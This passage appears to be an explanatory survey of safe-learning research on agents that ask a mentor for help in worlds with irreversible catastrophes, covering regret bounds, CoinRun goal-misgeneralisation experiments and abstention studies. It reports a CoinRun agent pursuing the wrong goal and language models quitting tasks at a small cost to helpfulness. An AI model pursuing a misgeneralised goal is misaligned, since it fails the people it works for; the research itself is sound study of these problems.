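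The construction works because the mentor's policy could be any of 2^10,000 patterns. Learning theorists have two standard measures of how varied a class of two-action policies is:

- The *VC dimension* is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class contains every possible pattern of actions.
- The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes that an adversary who picks the inputs one at a time can force on the best learner, even if some policy in the class is always right.

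For example, consider the class of policies that brake whenever the car ahead is closer than some threshold. Its VC dimension is 1, because no such policy accelerates at the shorter of two distances and brakes at the longer. But its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can keep choosing the midpoint of the range where the threshold might still lie.

Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent can succeed if the Littlestone dimension is finite. A finite VC dimension is also enough if the inputs are *smooth*, meaning that the adversary must choose a spread-out distribution of inputs rather than exact points. These conditions are also standard for learning when no mistake is catastrophic. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

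The agent still needs local generalisation. Without it, every departure from the mentor's policy could be fatal, so the agent would have to make no mistakes. Plaut and colleagues show that this is impossible even with a finite VC dimension and smooth inputs.

### Act in familiar states, ask in unfamiliar ones

The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward in a Markov decision process with irreversible actions and no resets. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, show that it can. Their agent has a *default learner*, an ordinary algorithm that predicts the mentor's actions, and a list of states where it asked for help, with the mentor's answers. At each step, it does the following:

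1. The default learner proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the nearest listed state in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If that state is more than a distance ε away, or there is no such state, the agent makes a query, takes the mentor's action and adds the state and action to the list.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.
5. With probability k/T, it also uses the mentor's answer for this step to train the default learner, making a query if it hasn't already. In a familiar state, it takes the proposed action even if the mentor disagrees.

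One possible default learner resembles a Bayesian mixture. It starts with equal weights on a finite set of policies that approximates the class, and draws its proposal according to the current weights. After each training query, it takes every policy that disagreed with the mentor and divides that policy's weight by e (about 2.7).

A nearby state counts only if the mentor took the proposed action there. Suppose the mentor braked in an almost identical state and the default learner proposes accelerating. The agent asks for help unless the mentor has also accelerated in a nearby state. So whenever the agent takes a wrong action without asking, the mentor has taken the same action in a state within distance ε. By local generalisation, the mistake adds at most Lε to the risk of catastrophe.

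If the class has Littlestone dimension d, a learner that saw every answer would make at most d mistakes. The default learner sees only a fraction k/T of the answers, so its expected number of mistakes is at most dT/k. The total added risk is at most Lε · dT/k.

The agent makes about k queries for training and, on average, at most dT/k more in unfamiliar states where the proposal was wrong. It also queries in unfamiliar states where the proposal was right. Each of these states is more than ε from every listed state with the same action, so a bounded space can fit only roughly (D/ε)ⁿ of them for each action, where D is the greatest distance between states.

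Plaut and colleagues set k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). Suppose T is a million, n = L = D = 1, d = 5 and there are two actions. Then k is about 32,000 and ε is 0.001. The default learner makes at most about 158 mistakes on average, which add at most 0.16 to the risk of catastrophe, and the agent makes about 34,000 queries. Reducing the bound on the added risk by a factor of ten requires a run 10,000 times as long.

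### From survival to reward

The same algorithm also earns a high reward in a world with traps. Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start from the same state and each goes through its own sequence of states. Unlike asymptotic optimality, this regret includes all the reward the agent loses in a trap that the mentor would have avoided.

Local generalisation now applies to the next state. If the agent copies what the mentor would do in another state, the probability of any set of next states changes by at most L times the distance between the two states. If the agent and the mentor start in identical copies of the world and face the same chance events, they stay in the same state until a mistake separates them. Each mistake does so with probability at most Lε. In the example, the probability that they ever separate is at most 0.16.

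At worst, the mentor then receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step and the agent receives nothing. The expected loss from ending up in worse states is therefore at most about 158,000 over a million steps. The mistaken actions themselves lose at most another 158. In general, regret and queries are both of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The exponent is below 1, so the average regret and the share of steps with queries both tend to zero. As far as Plaut and colleagues know, this is the first such guarantee for worlds with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets.

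The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows, because the agent needs queries throughout the space:

| Dimensions | Bound after a million steps | Share of steps | Steps until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 320,000 | 32% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 530,000 | 53% | 10²² |

At one step per second, 10²² steps would take more than 20,000 times the age of the universe. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because finding the finite approximation to the policy class takes a lot of computation. They expect that starting with recorded data could improve the bounds significantly, since the agent would not have to cover the whole space with queries.

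### A distance instead of a prior

Kosoy's delegating agent had a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the mentor, and Cohen and colleagues' querying imitator needed the mentor's true policy to have positive prior weight. Plaut and colleagues also assume realizability, since the mentor's policy must be in the policy class, but the class can be infinite. Their bound depends on the dimension of the class instead of the prior weight of the true policy, and their agent needs no model of how the world works.

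In return, the mentor must follow a fixed rule that depends only on the current state, whereas the querying imitator allowed mentors whose choices could be random and depend on the whole history. The mentor may take risks or earn a mediocre reward, but the theorem then guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor, while Kosoy's agent could outperform its mentor.

The most demanding new assumption is that states close together carry similar risks. In Plaut and colleagues' example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on two X-rays usually indicate similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a suitable description of the X-rays would have to place these two far apart. The agent must be able to calculate the distance to the nearest relevant state exactly, but it doesn't need to know L or the description itself.

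In the chemical plant, suppose the operator leaves the valve open in normal conditions, and the alarm changes only one reading among many, so the state moves by 0.01. Leaving the valve open once the alarm sounds is certain to be fatal, so L must be at least 100. If the plant otherwise matches the numerical example, the bound on the added risk rises from 0.16 to 16 and no longer limits the risk. The querying imitator avoids this problem because it queries the operator if any hypothesis in its top set treats the alarm as decisive, however small the change in the readings.

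The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* doesn't need a distance either, but its mixture must contain the true environment. Over T steps, the number of steps at which it does worse than its best mentor by more than a fixed amount grows at most roughly as T^(2/3), whatever the number of dimensions. Each comparison starts both the agent and the mentor from the agent's own history, so it doesn't count damage already done. The agent also relies heavily on its mentors at first. At step t, it starts a period of mentor control with probability t^(−1/3), and with a discount factor of 0.99 the period lasts about 17 ln t steps. Mentors thus take about 70 per cent of the actions around step one million, and about 4 per cent around step 10¹².

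### Can a learner recognise a new situation?

Researchers have used CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin, to test the idea of asking for help. During training, the coin is always at the right end of the level, and the agent learns to collect it about 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers move the coin, the agent runs past it to the right wall. Its training didn't show whether the goal was the coin or the wall.

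In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), the agent asks an expert program for an action when it is unusually uncertain about its choice. For example, it might ask when the probability of its most probable action is lower than in 80 per cent of training situations. Asking for help always improved performance, even when the agent did it very rarely. But the agent often started asking repeatedly only after it had made a mistake, which would be too late if the mistake were fatal.

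Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and co-authors, in which the first request hands control to the expert for the rest of the level. Two established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than randomly deciding at the start of each level whether to ask. Plaut suggests that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than these methods usually have to detect. One of the two best methods asked when even the agent's most likely action had a low probability. The other asked with a fixed probability at every step, so the agent was more likely to get help the longer it took. Plaut notes that this method works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun.

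The theorem assumes exact distances, so these experiments don't test it, but they suggest that this assumption would be hard to satisfy even in a simple game.

### Declining to act

A mentor may not be available for every system. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can only abstain or commit to a policy it has already learned. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and no information. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, but there is no limit on how much it can lose. One input, the origin, is completely familiar, and committing there gives a positive reward. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

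Caution does not guarantee low regret here either. Suppose L = 1 and an agent faces 1,000 inputs, each 1,000 from the origin. In one world, committing always gives a reward of 1, and in the other it always gives −999. An agent that never commits has regret of 1,000 in the first world, while an agent that commits even once has regret of at least 999 in the second. Any agent therefore has expected regret of at least 499.5 in one of the worlds.

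Liaw and Plaut's algorithm divides the space into small regions and commits only within a certain radius of the origin. If L = 1 and the radius is 10, no attempt can have an expected loss above 10. The agent stops committing in a region once it has enough evidence that the reward there is negative. Agents that run for longer use a larger radius. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, fewer of them fall outside the larger radius, and regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. The bound again worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions, and the agent can't improve the policy it commits to.

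Bonagiri and co-authors tested a simple form of abstention with language models in 2025. According to Plaut, they gave 12 models 144 tasks with simulated tools, and another model rated safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Instructions to quit in risky or unclear situations raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Only mentioning that the model could quit raised safety by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. The researchers did not compare these prompts with one that asked for safe behaviour without mentioning quitting, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attention to safety.
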